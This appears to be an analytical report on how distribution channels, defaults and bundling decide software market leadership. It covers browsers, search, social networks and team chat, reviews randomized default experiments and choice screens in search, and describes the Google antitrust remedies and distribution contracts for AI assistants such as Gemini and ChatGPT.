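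AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998. AOL executives told their board that adopting Netscape's browser would raise Netscape's share of the browser market from about 50% to 65%. AOL kept Internet Explorer anyway, partly to keep its own place on the Windows desktop, which had brought in 11% of its new subscribers the previous year.

Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies. The D.C. Circuit appeals court (2001) overturned that order but upheld the central ruling that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems. The court did not need to decide whether Navigator would have kept its lead in a fair contest, so the legal outcome is weaker evidence about what caused Netscape's decline than the comparison between internet providers.

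### How much distribution did for browsers

Bresnahan and Yin (2005), in *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choices*, used the same data to estimate how distribution and technical improvements affected how quickly people adopted new browser versions and which brand they used. Distribution with new computers had the larger effect on both. (This is Pai-Ling Yin, not the Eden Yin who worked with Tellis.)

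In an interview quoted in the blog post *Channels vs. Superior Product* (2006), Yin said that distribution affected the speed of adoption twice as much as technical progress, measured by the release of new versions. The ratio applies to the changes of the late 1990s. A bigger technical advance, or a faster way to download software, could make technical progress matter more than distribution.

Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin (2011), in a preliminary draft titled *Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice*, asked why the browser that came with a computer had such an advantage. People might dislike the trouble of downloading another one, see little difference between browsers, or not know what else was available. The researchers had both users' answers to questions about their browser and the correct answers, so they could identify people who were poorly informed. They concluded that the effort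 of finding out about new versions mattered far more than the other two reasons.

In their model, a user can sensibly choose not to learn about a new product. Suppose that learning about a new browser takes effort she values at $20, and there is a 25% chance that it will be worth $40 more to her than her present one. The expected gain is only $10, so she does not look, and she never discovers the new browser even if it is the better one.

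Google released Chrome in 2008, when Internet Explorer still came with every Windows computer, and by 2012 Chrome had become the new leader, according to the measurement firm StatCounter. Downloading a browser had become easy by then. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, argues that broadband had transformed how people got software. Chrome was also fast, and Google advertised it on the most visited home page in the world. *The rise of Chrome* concludes that the shift probably had both technical and marketing causes. No comparison like the one between internet providers exists to separate the effects of these causes, but Chrome's rise shows that a preinstalled product can lose when switching is easy and a rival has another way to reach users.

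### Search

Jonathon Fletcher built JumpStation, one of the first web search engines, in 1993. He could not find investors and it closed the next year, so a study of surviving firms would miss it. Lycos, Excite, AltaVista and others followed. Google was a late entrant when it became a company in 1998.

Google's main technical advance was PageRank, which ranked a page by the links to it and gave more weight to links from highly ranked pages. Most earlier engines relied much more on the words in a page, which anyone could repeat to attract visitors. In the 1998 paper that introduced Google, its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, reported that only one of the four leading commercial engines listed itself in the top ten results when someone searched for its name. They had an interest in making their competitors look bad, but any reader could repeat the test.

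Google handled about 500,000 searches a day in early 1999 and 18 million by the middle of 2000. It had no browser, operating system or large advertising budget, but it got help from other websites. Netscape chose Google to provide search on its website in 1999, and Yahoo, then one of the most popular websites, did the same in June 2000.

The Yahoo deal shows how a company can lose by distributing a supplier's product. Yahoo displayed Google's name beside the results, so its users learned where the results came from. Yahoo switched to its own search technology in 2004, but Google's share of US searches still rose from about 35% at the start of 2005 to about 58% at the end of 2007, according to the measurement firm comScore. This suggests that Google did not depend on Yahoo's visitors.

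By then Google had begun paying other companies to make it their default, so its later growth may not be due to quality alone. Microsoft is a more informative case. In those years it owned the dominant browser and used it to promote its own search engine, yet its share of US searches fell from about 16% to 10%. Users can switch search engines with almost no effort and judge many results within seconds, which makes it easier for a better product to beat one with better distribution.

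### Social networks

SixDegrees opened in 1997 and let people list their friends and browse other people's connections. It closed within a few years, when many of its users' friends were still not online. Friendster launched in 2002 and became the early leader, attracting millions of users within months. But its servers were overloaded, and pages sometimes took most of a minute to load.

MySpace opened in August 2003 and soon had more traffic than Friendster. Its parent company, eUniverse, could promote it to about 20 million existing users and email subscribers. MySpace also worked more reliably than Friendster and let people customise their pages, which appealed to bands and their fans. Distribution and quality both favoured MySpace, and nobody has the data to separate their effects.

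Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook at Harvard in February 2004 with no distribution beyond the campus. He extended it to other universities one at a time, then to schools, and opened it to the general public in September 2006. New students therefore joined a network that already included many of their classmates, which mattered more than the network's total size. MySpace initially had far more users and a rich owner, News Corporation, which had bought it in 2005 for $580 million, but Facebook overtook it worldwide in 2008.

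Google launched its social network, Google+, in June 2011 and promoted it through search, Gmail, Android and YouTube. For a time, new Google accounts came with a Google+ profile, and from late 2013 people needed one to comment on YouTube. Google announced 90 million users in January 2012, but comScore estimated that visitors spent an average of about three minutes on the site that month, compared with more than seven hours on Facebook. In 2018 Google disclosed that 90% of visits to Google+ lasted less than five seconds. It closed the consumer version in April 2019.

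Reviewers liked Google+'s video calls and its method of sorting contacts into groups. But people who arrived through a Google account found few friends using it, and those friends were already on Facebook. Google had almost unlimited reach and could practically force people to try the product, but it could not retain them. This problem was hard to see in Google's published user numbers, which included people Google had signed up as well as people who wanted a social network.

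### Team chat

The software company 37signals began selling Campfire, a web-based chat service for teams, in 2006. Slack opened to the public in February 2014 and became the early leader, mostly because small groups of employees adopted the free version and then persuaded their employers to pay. Microsoft announced Teams in November 2016 and included it in its Office 365 business suites at no extra charge.

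By the companies' own counts, Slack had 10 million daily users in January 2019 and 12 million that October. Teams had 13 million in July 2019, 20 million in November and 75 million in April 2020, after the pandemic had closed offices. It reached 145 million a year later. The companies defined daily users differently, and Teams combines chat with video meetings, so some of its users may have rarely used the chat. Even so, the gap is large enough that Teams was clearly the more widely used product.

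Teams closely fits the pattern of platform envelopment, in which a company adds a rival's function to a bundle its customers already buy. An employer with Office 365 could use Teams at no extra charge or pay separately for Slack. Slack's defenders said it was easier to use and its customers spent more time in it. Microsoft's defenders could reply that Teams offered video calls, document editing and central administration in one place. Nobody has published a comparison for team chat like those Liebowitz and Margolis made for spreadsheets.

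Slack kept growing despite Microsoft's bundling. Its revenue rose from about $630 million in the year to January 2020 to about $900 million the following year, and Salesforce, a maker of business software, bought it in 2021 for nearly $28 billion. As with browsers, Microsoft seems to have gained more by reaching organisations that had not yet chosen a product than by taking its rival's customers. The pandemic created millions of new users within weeks. It also made Zoom, a video-meeting company with no office suite, widely known, which shows that a company could reach new users without a bundle.

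Slack complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, in July 2020. The Commission opened an investigation in 2023, and Microsoft began selling versions of its suites without Teams, first in Europe and later worldwide. The Commission considered these changes insufficient, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Microsoft's Teams pledges satisfy EU commission* (2025). It was concerned that Microsoft had abused its dominant position since at least April 2019 by tying Teams to Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *No more Teams huddle?*.

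The European Commission closed the case in September 2025 without ruling that Microsoft had broken the law. Microsoft made binding promises to sell the suites without Teams at a lower price and to let customers with long-term licences switch to them, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*. It also agreed to make some important functions of its other products work with Teams' rivals. Microsoft applied the new prices worldwide from November 2025.

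These changes came more than five years after Slack's complaint, when most large organisations had already chosen a product. They may also help measure the bundle's effect. From October 2023 to April 2024, Microsoft sold suites without Teams in Europe but not in most other places, so a researcher could compare how many new business customers in each region took up Teams during those months. However, leaving Teams out saved customers only about €2 per user a month, so even a clean comparison would measure the effect of a small discount, not of removing Microsoft's whole advantage.

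### Comparing the five markets

| Market and first product | Change of leader | New leader's main channel | Was its product better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets: VisiCalc, 1979 | VisiCalc to 1-2-3, 1983 | Computer dealers | Yes |
| | 1-2-3 to Excel, about 1993 | Windows and Microsoft's office suite | Yes, in most reviews |
| Browsers: WorldWideWeb, 1990 | Navigator to Internet Explorer, about 1998 | New computers and internet providers | About equal for most of its rise |
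| | Internet Explorer to Chrome, 2012 | Downloads, promoted by Google | Faster at its launch |
| Search: JumpStation and others, 1993 | Earlier engines to Google, early 2000s | Its own website and those of partners | Yes |
| Social networks: SixDegrees, 1997 | Friendster to MySpace, 2004 | Its parent company's users | More reliable |
| | MySpace to Facebook, 2008 | One university at a time | Hard to separate from who used it |
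| Team chat: Campfire, 2006 | Slack to Teams, 2019 | Microsoft's office suites | Disputed |

These cases became famous partly because a leader fell, so they are a selective sample. Tellis and colleagues used a less selective one, made up of the most important personal computer categories for which they could find data. Even there, the leader changed at least once in 17 of the 19 markets, over an average period of about nine years. Software markets therefore do seem to have changed leaders often, at least in the 1980s and 1990s.

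Hindsight is harder to correct for. Google connected Google+ to YouTube and Gmail, and because Google+ failed, that decision looks like an attempt to force an unwanted product on people. If it had succeeded, writers would credit the same decision. An explanation that could fit either outcome is weak evidence. More reliable evidence comes from cases where the product was the same but the channel differed, as with Internet Explorer at different internet providers, or where a company with a strong channel had a product that reviewers thought worse, as with Microsoft Money.

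That evidence suggests distribution matters most when products are about equally good. Microsoft began bundling Internet Explorer with Windows in July 1995, but six months later the browser had only about 5% of use. Its share grew quickly only once it was nearly as good as Navigator, and from then on the deals with internet providers made an enormous difference. Among the winners, only Teams may have been worse than the leader it overtook, and people still disagree about that.

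The new leaders also tended to arrive with a wave of new users or a new kind of computing. Lotus gained from the IBM PC, Excel from Windows, Internet Explorer from the spread of home internet access, and Teams from the pandemic. Many people who haven't chosen a product will take the first acceptable one they come across. If this pattern holds, putting Gemini on phones should help Google most among people who have never used an AI assistant, provided Gemini handles their requests about as well as ChatGPT does.

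## Experiments on defaults: what happens when users are switched

Experiments that randomly assign different defaults to similar people can separate the effect of a product from that of its distribution channel, which is rarely possible with the software histories. Researchers have run such experiments with search engines on people's own computers, but apparently not yet with AI assistants.

### Paying Google users to try Bing

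In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google owes its position to its quality, to being the default, or to users who don't know how good the alternatives are. In March and April 2024 they recruited American adults who used Google's Chrome or Microsoft's Edge on a desktop or laptop. A total of 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, from before the first survey until two months after it. The researchers dropped people who searched very little, had no clear main search engine or left early. Of the remaining 1,461, about 96% used Google.

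The researchers assigned the Google users to four groups at random.

| Group | What the researchers asked of Google users | Bing's share of the group's searches afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Read how to change their bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice | Choose a default search engine, with instructions for setting it | 2.5% |
| Paid switch | Use Bing for 14 days for $1, $10 or $25, then choose a default | 22% |
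| Default change | Use Bing for two days for $10, with no further instructions | 40% |

Making Google users choose a search engine had almost no effect, as only 1.2% switched to Bing. That is about two people in a group of 149, so the true rate could be as high as 5%, but even that would leave Google dominant. Among Bing users, most of whom had Edge, 14% switched to Google when asked to choose, although this group had only 32 people.

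Payments had a much larger effect. While they lasted, Bing's share of searches was 31% among people offered $1, 64% at $10 and 74% at $25. Many Google users evidently don't care much which search engine they use, but a minority would not give up Google for two weeks even for $25.

When the two weeks ended, the researchers asked the paid-switch group to choose a default again, with no money at stake. Of those who had taken $10 to switch, 33% kept Bing. People who accept such an offer probably dislike Bing less than those who refuse it, so a fairer comparison includes both. In the last week of the study, Bing had 22% of searches in the whole paid-switch group, against 2.5% in the active-choice group. The only planned difference between these two groups was the offer to use Bing first.

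Two weeks of use improved Google users' opinion of Bing. On average, the gap between their ratings of the two search engines' overall quality shrank by about a third. Their ratings of AI chat went from slightly favoring Google to slightly favoring Bing. Of those who kept Bing and answered an exit survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give both reasons).

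In another test, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for some participants, putting the least relevant links at the top. These participants ended up rating Bing's links only slightly lower than they had at the start, which means Google users had expected the real Bing to be almost as bad as the reversed version. Reversing the results had no clear effect on how many people kept Bing, but the estimate is imprecise and allows for a drop of up to 9 percentage points.

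### What happened to 100 people offered a new default

The default-change group most closely resembles people who buy a device with an unfamiliar search engine already set. Of the Google users offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, 81% accepted. Among those who switched, 66% were still using Bing after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. These figures equal about 53%, 49% and 37% of everyone who received the offer. Bing's share of recorded searches was similar, settling at 40% after four weeks for the whole group, including people who had refused.

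In the exit survey, 38% of those who stayed said they wanted to keep using Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. If those answers hold for everyone who stayed, about 14 of the 37 stayed because they preferred Bing, and about 16 because they forgot to return to Google or found it too much effort.

This group kept using Bing more than the paid-switch group did, even though it was paid for only two days. More people accepted the shorter offer, which explains part of the gap. Those who accepted were also more likely to stay with Bing (46% compared with 33%), probably because nobody asked them to choose again.

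The participants had just followed instructions for changing the setting, so they knew how to reverse it. A buyer who has never seen the settings page might stay with a default for longer. But paid participants who know that an extension is recording their searches may feel somewhat obliged to give the product a chance.

### Why a default works mainly by preventing trial

Allcott and colleagues used the results to estimate a model with three obstacles to leaving a default. Switching may take effort, users may not be paying attention, and they may underestimate a rival they have never used. A user who is paying attention switches if the rival's expected benefit exceeds the effort of switching. For Chrome users, who start with Google, this gives

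**Bing's share = share of users who ever pay attention × share of those who expect to be better off with Bing**

The estimated cost of switching was less than one cent per two weeks of use. Inattention mattered much more, because 34% of users never reconsidered their search engine. The other 66% did so often.

Beliefs about quality mattered most for Bing's share. In the model, if all Chrome users were attentive but kept their current beliefs, only about 3% would choose Bing. If they also knew Bing's quality from two weeks' experience, 18% would choose it. If they had that knowledge but a third of them remained inattentive, Bing's share would be 12% (66% × 18%).

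Few people want Bing, so the default on Chrome protects Google mainly by making it unlikely that people will ever use Bing and find out that they like it. Schmalensee predicted this advantage for the first brand of an experience good, but here it comes from being the default, and Google was a late entrant in search.

The median Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and experience with Bing reduced that by an estimated 21 cents. This small shift was enough to change many people's choices because so many were close to indifferent.

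Allcott and colleagues model the change as learning, but the exit survey suggests that some of it may be habit. They found that replacing learning with habit in the model left the predicted market shares almost the same. The distinction still matters for judging the result, because someone who learns that Bing is good has corrected a mistake, while someone who gets used to Bing might have got used to any adequate search engine.

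### Forcing a default and delaying the choice

The researchers then adjusted the mix of browsers to match the US desktop market, where Bing had 11% of searches, and simulated several policies. They measured the effect on users using consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

| Simulated change | Bing's share | Change in consumer surplus per user per year |
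|---|---|---|
| No change | 11% | $0 |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs | 24% | +$5.92 |
| Chrome users choose a search engine when they install the browser | 12% | +$0.07 |
| Bing becomes the default in every browser | 50% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 26% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 11% | +$0.01 |

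Without any obstacles, three quarters of searches would still go to Google, so most of its lead reflects what people prefer. But because of the obstacles, Bing has less than half the share it could otherwise have.

Making Bing the default everywhere would give it half the market but leave users much worse off, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay with Bing and never revisit the setting. The size of this loss depends on how strongly they prefer Google, which the experiment could not measure above $25 for two weeks. Allcott and colleagues therefore capped preferences at $25. Raising the cap to $50 increases the annual loss from about $73 to $110.

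They proposed the delayed choice screen to get the benefit of trial without this loss. Everyone would start with Bing, and after two weeks the browser would ask Chrome users to choose. Google's share would fall by about 15 percentage points, and users would be very slightly better off on average. The calculation assumes that people go through this only once every six years, when they replace their computer. More frequent trials could turn the gain into a loss.

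The data-sharing result is more speculative. The researchers estimated from Bing's records that access to Google's data would raise the rate at which people click Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. Few users would notice the difference, and people who never try Bing could not. The simulations also leave out how Google might respond, including whether a stronger rival would lead it to invest more in quality.

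### How far to trust the experiment

The participants were younger than American adults overall (36 on average, compared with 48) and more likely to have a college degree (58%, compared with 33%). They all took surveys for money, so a $10 offer may have influenced them more than it would other people. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to match computer users by age, income and education, their conclusions changed little, but reweighting can't correct for an unusual interest in small payments.

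The researchers had ties to both Microsoft and Google. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff had worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. Gentzkow had consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. In an article for ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, the researchers say Microsoft had no right to review the paper. Allcott's registry entry, *Default Effects in Web Search* (2024), dates the analysis plan to February 2024, before recruitment began, which limited the researchers' freedom to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

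### Choice screens in Europe, Russia and Turkey

Regulators have tried similar changes across whole countries. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compared three of these interventions and found that Google lost less than 1 percentage point of market share in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but more than 10 points in both Russia and Turkey.

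The policies were quite different, as Decarolis and colleagues explained in a 2023 version of the study. In Europe, only people setting up a new Android device saw a choice screen. In Russia, all Android users could choose between Google and two local companies, Yandex and Mail.ru. Turkey's competition authority made Google change its contracts instead of requiring a choice screen. Phone makers could then pick another default, and Huawei switched its phones to Yandex.

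In the 2023 version, Decarolis and colleagues also estimated that showing the European screen on every Android device would have reduced Google's share by about 3 points. The larger audience can therefore explain only part of the Russian result. Yandex was already popular in Russia and offered a service of comparable quality, so many people who saw the screen there knew an alternative they liked, while few in Europe did. Google at first auctioned places on the European screen, then from September 2021 showed the most popular search engines for free. This made its largest competitor in each country more likely to appear, but they found no significant effect on Google's share.

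Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, argues that Russia should not count as evidence for choice screens, because the Russian authorities also ended Google's exclusive deals with phone makers and let them preinstall its rivals. The EU's Digital Markets Act extended choice screens to Apple devices in March 2024. He estimates that it reduced Google's share of mobile search by about 0.6 percentage points and Chrome's share of browsing by 1.8. An earlier screen, which Microsoft had to show European Windows users from 2010, reduced Internet Explorer's share by about 2 points.

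National figures can understate the effect of a choice screen on the people who see it, because they also count everyone who doesn't. But in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, everyone in the active-choice group faced the choice, and hardly anyone left Google. The small effect is more believable because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses and give similar results.

DuckDuckGo, a search company that stood to gain from choice screens, produced a much larger estimate. It tested a menu on 12,000 people and predicted that Google's share of mobile search would fall by 20% in the United States, 22% in Britain and 16% in Australia, according to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020). Vasquez Duque argues that people in paid tests study such menus more carefully than they would on their own phones. That can't fully explain the larger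 estimate, because Allcott and colleagues also paid their participants, although those participants had to use the search engine they chose.

### An unfinished experiment on phones

Allcott and colleagues could not run parts of their experiment on phones, where defaults may be harder to change. *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment meant to fill this gap, with six groups on computers and nine on iPhones. Some iPhone users run a small program that changes their default to DuckDuckGo. Others get a list of search engines, with Google last for one group and left out for another. The researchers measure which search engine people use at the start and again after a delay, and what they think of each one.

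The group that can't choose Google should be especially informative. If many of its members later go back to Google, despite having to find the setting themselves, inattention matters less on phones than it did on computers. If they stay and rate their new search engine more highly, the case for learning is stronger. Kandula and colleagues were still collecting data in September 2025 and do not appear to have published results by December 2026.

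### What carries over to AI assistants

No published experiment appears to have changed people's default AI assistant at random. The closest is a 28-day trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), in which researchers told people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and assigned many of them a topic. Even this assigned use changed whether people later preferred to talk to an AI or a person. But the trial didn't offer a choice between AI products, so it can't show whether someone made to use Gemini would give up ChatGPT.

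The effect of experience is the part of the search result most likely to apply to AI assistants. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users. In it, 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it. The gap for ChatGPT was smaller, at 24 points. Zou, who works at the company Profound, concludes that users come to trust an assistant by using it. Some of the gap must have the opposite cause, because people who already trust Claude are more likely to start using it. A randomized trial like the one with Bing could separate the two effects.

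Users' unfamiliarity with rivals probably protects the leading assistant less than it protects Google in search. Allcott and colleagues studied only people with one main search engine, who did nearly all their searches on it. In Zou's survey, four in five users had tried a second assistant, but a user who has tried one rival still knows little about the others.

The legal paper *Models V. Markets* goes further and argues that inertia explains little about how people search. It points out that people often override defaults and use several services, and that Google fell behind in AI answers despite its control of search. These are fair objections to the idea that a default locks everyone in, but they are consistent with the experiment, in which most people who accepted the new default left it within two months and a large minority stayed.

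A default also has less effect on an assistant that people have to open. Someone who types a question into a browser's address bar uses the default search engine without thinking, but opening an assistant's app is a deliberate choice. The findings from search experiments apply better to an assistant that appears when a phone's owner holds down a button or types in the phone's search box. Switching costs, which were negligible in search, may also matter more for assistants that store a user's history.

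The most common default in desktop search is the market leader, but on Android phones the default can help Gemini, which has fewer users than ChatGPT. The result for Bing is therefore more relevant to Gemini. Bing kept about 40% of one group's searches even though most of the group had initially thought Google was much better. This is a reason to take Gemini's position on phones seriously. But the 40% figure doesn't predict Gemini's share, because the participants replaced one search engine with another, while an Android owner can add Gemini and keep ChatGPT.

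Regulation may soon provide a better test. In July 2026 the European Commission adopted measures to help other companies' AI assistants compete with Gemini on Android devices. If the measures change which assistant people get on a new phone in the EU but not elsewhere, researchers could compare the two groups of countries, as Decarolis and colleagues did for search. They would need to measure how much people use each assistant, not just whether they use it.

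## Contracts and court cases over access to users

Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers $26.3 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). That was almost four times all its other search costs combined. The number became public through *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that the US government and a group of states brought in 2020. Records from that case, and from newer disputes over AI assistants, show what companies will pay for access to users. They show less clearly whether a company is buying customers or keeping rivals from reaching those customers.

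### What a payment for a default can reveal

The most a company should be willing to pay for a default is

**(margin per user × additional users) + value of keeping a rival out**

The margin is what the company earns from a user after subtracting the cost of serving them. Additional users are those who would not have used the product without the default. There are usually far fewer of them than there are people who use the product through the default.

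Suppose a phone maker sells the default search position on its phones. The leading search company earns $20 a year from each user, and its rival earns $10 because it attracts fewer advertisers. Either company would have 3 million more users if it won the default than if the other did. The leader would therefore pay up to $60 million a year and the rival up to $30 million, so the leader wins by bidding slightly more than $30 million.

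Suppose the default would also help the rival improve its product and take 2 million of the leader's users on other phones. Those 2 million users are worth $40 million to the leader and $20 million to the rival. The leader would then pay up to $100 million and the rival up to $50 million, so the leader wins at just over $50 million. It is paying partly to keep the rival weak, yet the price is still below the $60 million that the 3 million users alone are worth to it.

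Even a price of $90 million would not prove that the leader wanted to keep the rival out. If the default brought 5 million additional users instead of 3 million, those users alone would be worth $100 million. To tell whether the leader was paying to gain users or to block the rival, an outsider needs a good estimate of how many users the default adds, or contract terms that make little sense unless the buyer wants to exclude a rival.

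### Google's contract with Apple

According to Judge Amit Mehta's findings in the Google case, Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 for searches worldwide, mainly to be the default in Apple's Safari browser. In 2020, when the payment was a little over half as large, Google's internal model predicted that without the default it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on iPhones and iPads, and between $28.2 billion and $32.7 billion in net revenue. Net revenue is not profit, but the predicted loss was so much larger than the payment that Google's desire for users could explain the whole payment.

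The prediction depends on how many people would go back to Google on their own. In 2016 Google expected to recover only 30% of the lost searches on iPhones but 70% on Mac computers. In the Bing experiment, most people who accepted the new default soon left it. This also suggests that many computer users would return to Google, but the experiment did not cover phones.

Microsoft also wanted Bing to be Apple's default search engine. In 2015 it offered Apple 90% of its revenue from the resulting searches, or a little under $20 billion over five years. It later offered 100%, and proposed selling Bing to Apple. Apple expected about $40 billion from Google over the same period, although Google paid a smaller percentage. Eddy Cue, who led the negotiations for Apple, thought Bing was worse than Google at both search and advertising.

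A company's bid to be the default can reflect both the quality of its product and the advantages it bought with earlier default contracts. Google earned more from each search partly because its many users attracted advertisers and gave it data to improve its results, and some of those users came from earlier contracts.

The contract's terms are better evidence of Google's motive than the price. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be free to choose other search engines while still receiving a share of revenue from searches that went to Google, and Google refused both times. In 2016, Google added a term requiring Apple to keep its use of the default "substantially similar" to earlier versions, because a Safari feature had begun sending people straight to websites without a Google search.

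Google also paid Apple for searches that people made in Chrome, which Apple did not preinstall. A company that only wanted the additional searches from Safari would have less reason to pay for Chrome searches. But the two companies may have agreed on a total and found a convenient way to divide it. Mehta made no finding about Google's intent, because the law did not require one.

### The 2024 ruling

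In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. About half of US searches went through defaults covered by Google's contracts.

| How people made the search | Share of US searches |
|---|---|
| Defaults on Apple devices | 28% |
| Defaults on Android devices | 19.4% |
| Defaults in other companies' browsers, such as Firefox | 2.3% |
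| Chrome that the user had downloaded | about 20% |
| Other ways, including Google's own website and app | about 30% |

These percentages measure how searches reached a search engine, not how many searches Google would have lost without the contracts. Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine and that many people would choose it anyway. But he concluded that the contracts closed a large part of the market to rivals, kept them from getting the data they needed to improve, and gave them less reason to invest.

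One of his examples was Neeva, a start-up that raised enough money to build its own search index but could not become a default option in the major browsers. Its co-founder Sridhar Ramaswamy testified that it failed because it couldn't get enough regular users. Neeva also charged for subscriptions while Google was free, so its lack of distribution was probably not the only reason it failed.

Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, used a mathematical model to explain how defaults can matter even when changing them is easy. Two search engines compete, and each gets better as more people use it. If both show the same amount of advertising, giving the leader the default raises its market share by

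***σ* / 2(*t* − *η*)**

Here *σ* is the cost of switching, *t* is how strongly people's tastes differ, and *η* is how much a search engine improves with use. If *σ* is 0.1 and *t* is 1, the default adds 5 percentage points when search engines do not learn from their users (*η* = 0), but 10 points when *η* is 0.5. The effect doubles because each person who stays with the leader makes its product better and the rival's worse, which leads others to stay too.

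In Hovenkamp's model, a leader's defaults discourage rivals from entering and investing, while a weaker company's defaults can help competition if they cover only a small part of the market. He therefore doubts that banning all default contracts is the best policy. His model applies less well to AI assistants because it assumes each person uses only one product. It also doesn't establish how large *η* is in practice. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would barely increase Bing's share, which suggests that learning may have a smaller effect than Mehta believed.

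### Remedies that cover AI

Mehta decided on the remedies in another *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025). He rejected the government's requests that he make Google sell Chrome, stop paying for defaults and show users a choice of search engines. He thought ending the payments would badly hurt the companies that receive them, and he saw no good evidence that choice screens increase competition.

Google may still pay for defaults, but it can't sign exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It also can't require a phone maker to take one of these products to get another or to get its app store. Google must share some of its search index and data on how people use its results with qualified competitors, and supply them with search results and advertisements. The restrictions last six years.

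Generative AI had hardly featured in the 2023 trial, but it became central to the remedies. Mehta included it because chatbots and search engines both answer a wide range of questions, and because he did not want Google to use its search business to dominate AI as well. The data sharing can help AI companies directly, because assistants often look up web pages before answering, especially about recent events. Google had turned down OpenAI's request for access to its search results. Under the ruling, an AI company can qualify for access if it plans to compete in the search market or against search engines, meets security standards and poses no risk to national security.

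The two sides could not agree on the details, so Mehta settled them in a further *Memorandum Opinion* in December (2025). Google wanted multi-year contracts that its partners could leave each year. Mehta required every default contract to end after one year, because partners had usually renewed their old contracts without seriously considering anyone else. He also treated each device separately, even phones of the same model, so Samsung can sell some phones with Gemini as the default and others with ChatGPT, and still receive Google's payments for the first group.

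Google also argued that it had no market power in AI, so it should be free to offer apps such as Maps and YouTube on the condition that a partner distribute only Google's AI products. Mehta refused, reasoning that Google would be repeating with AI what it had done illegally with search.

A one-year limit lets rivals bid more often, but it doesn't help them offer more money. In the phone maker example, the leader would still win the auction every year. State governments argue similarly in their appeal that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes Mehta as saying he would reconsider banning payments if the other remedies did not restore enough competition.

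Both sides have appealed to the D.C. Circuit. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government and the states want the court to uphold the ruling against Google but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the whole ruling overturned. It argues that it competed on the merits and that antitrust law never forbids this, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

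The two sides jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so a decision is unlikely before 2027. They are still arguing before Mehta over how to carry out the remedies. Google says the government's proposed measures go beyond what he ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

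### Contracts for AI assistants

Google and its rivals have made many of the same kinds of contracts for AI assistants. The court records describe several of them, with most prices redacted, and company announcements describe others.

| Companies | Dates | What users get | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Motorola | June 2024 to September 2025 | Gemini on the home screen of four devices | Google pays for each Gemini subscription |
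| OpenAI and Apple | From December 2024 | ChatGPT available through Siri and other Apple features | Apple gets a share of revenue |
| Google and Samsung | January 2025 to December 2027, renewable for a year | Gemini preinstalled, and opened by a side button or spoken phrase | Google pays fixed sums, a fee per device and a share of revenue |
| Perplexity and Motorola | 2025 | Perplexity preinstalled, but not on the home screen | Not public |
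| Perplexity and Snap | Announced November 2025 | Perplexity inside Snapchat | $400 million over a year, in cash and shares |
| Google and Apple | Announced January 2026, for several years | A new Siri based on Gemini models | Apple pays Google, reportedly about $1 billion a year |

Samsung's contract is the most detailed. To receive Google's payments, Samsung must put Gemini in a set place among the phone's apps and make it the assistant that opens when the owner holds the side button. Some of the fixed payments depend on how much people use Gemini, which gives Samsung a reason to promote it after selling the phone. Samsung is still free to install other assistants, give them their own buttons or spoken phrases, and put them on the home screen. In February 2026, it announced that its new phones would also include Perplexity, which would have its own spoken phrase.

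Only weeks before the remedies hearing in April 2025, Google sent letters to three Android partners waiving contract terms that had limited their freedom to preinstall and promote rival assistants. Judge Mehta thought the case had already changed how Google behaved. Contracts that companies sign during such a case may therefore be poor evidence of what they would sign otherwise.

OpenAI's contract with Apple gives Apple users access to ChatGPT itself, while Google's supplies the model behind Apple's own assistant. Apple and Google said in their joint statement that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini and would run on Apple's devices and private servers. People who use the new Siri are using Google's technology without becoming users of the Gemini app. Apple pays Google for the model, at a price Bloomberg reported two months before the statement, whereas Google pays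 Apple under their search contract. Apple already had excellent distribution, so its decision to buy a good model from Google is evidence that it needed more than access to users.

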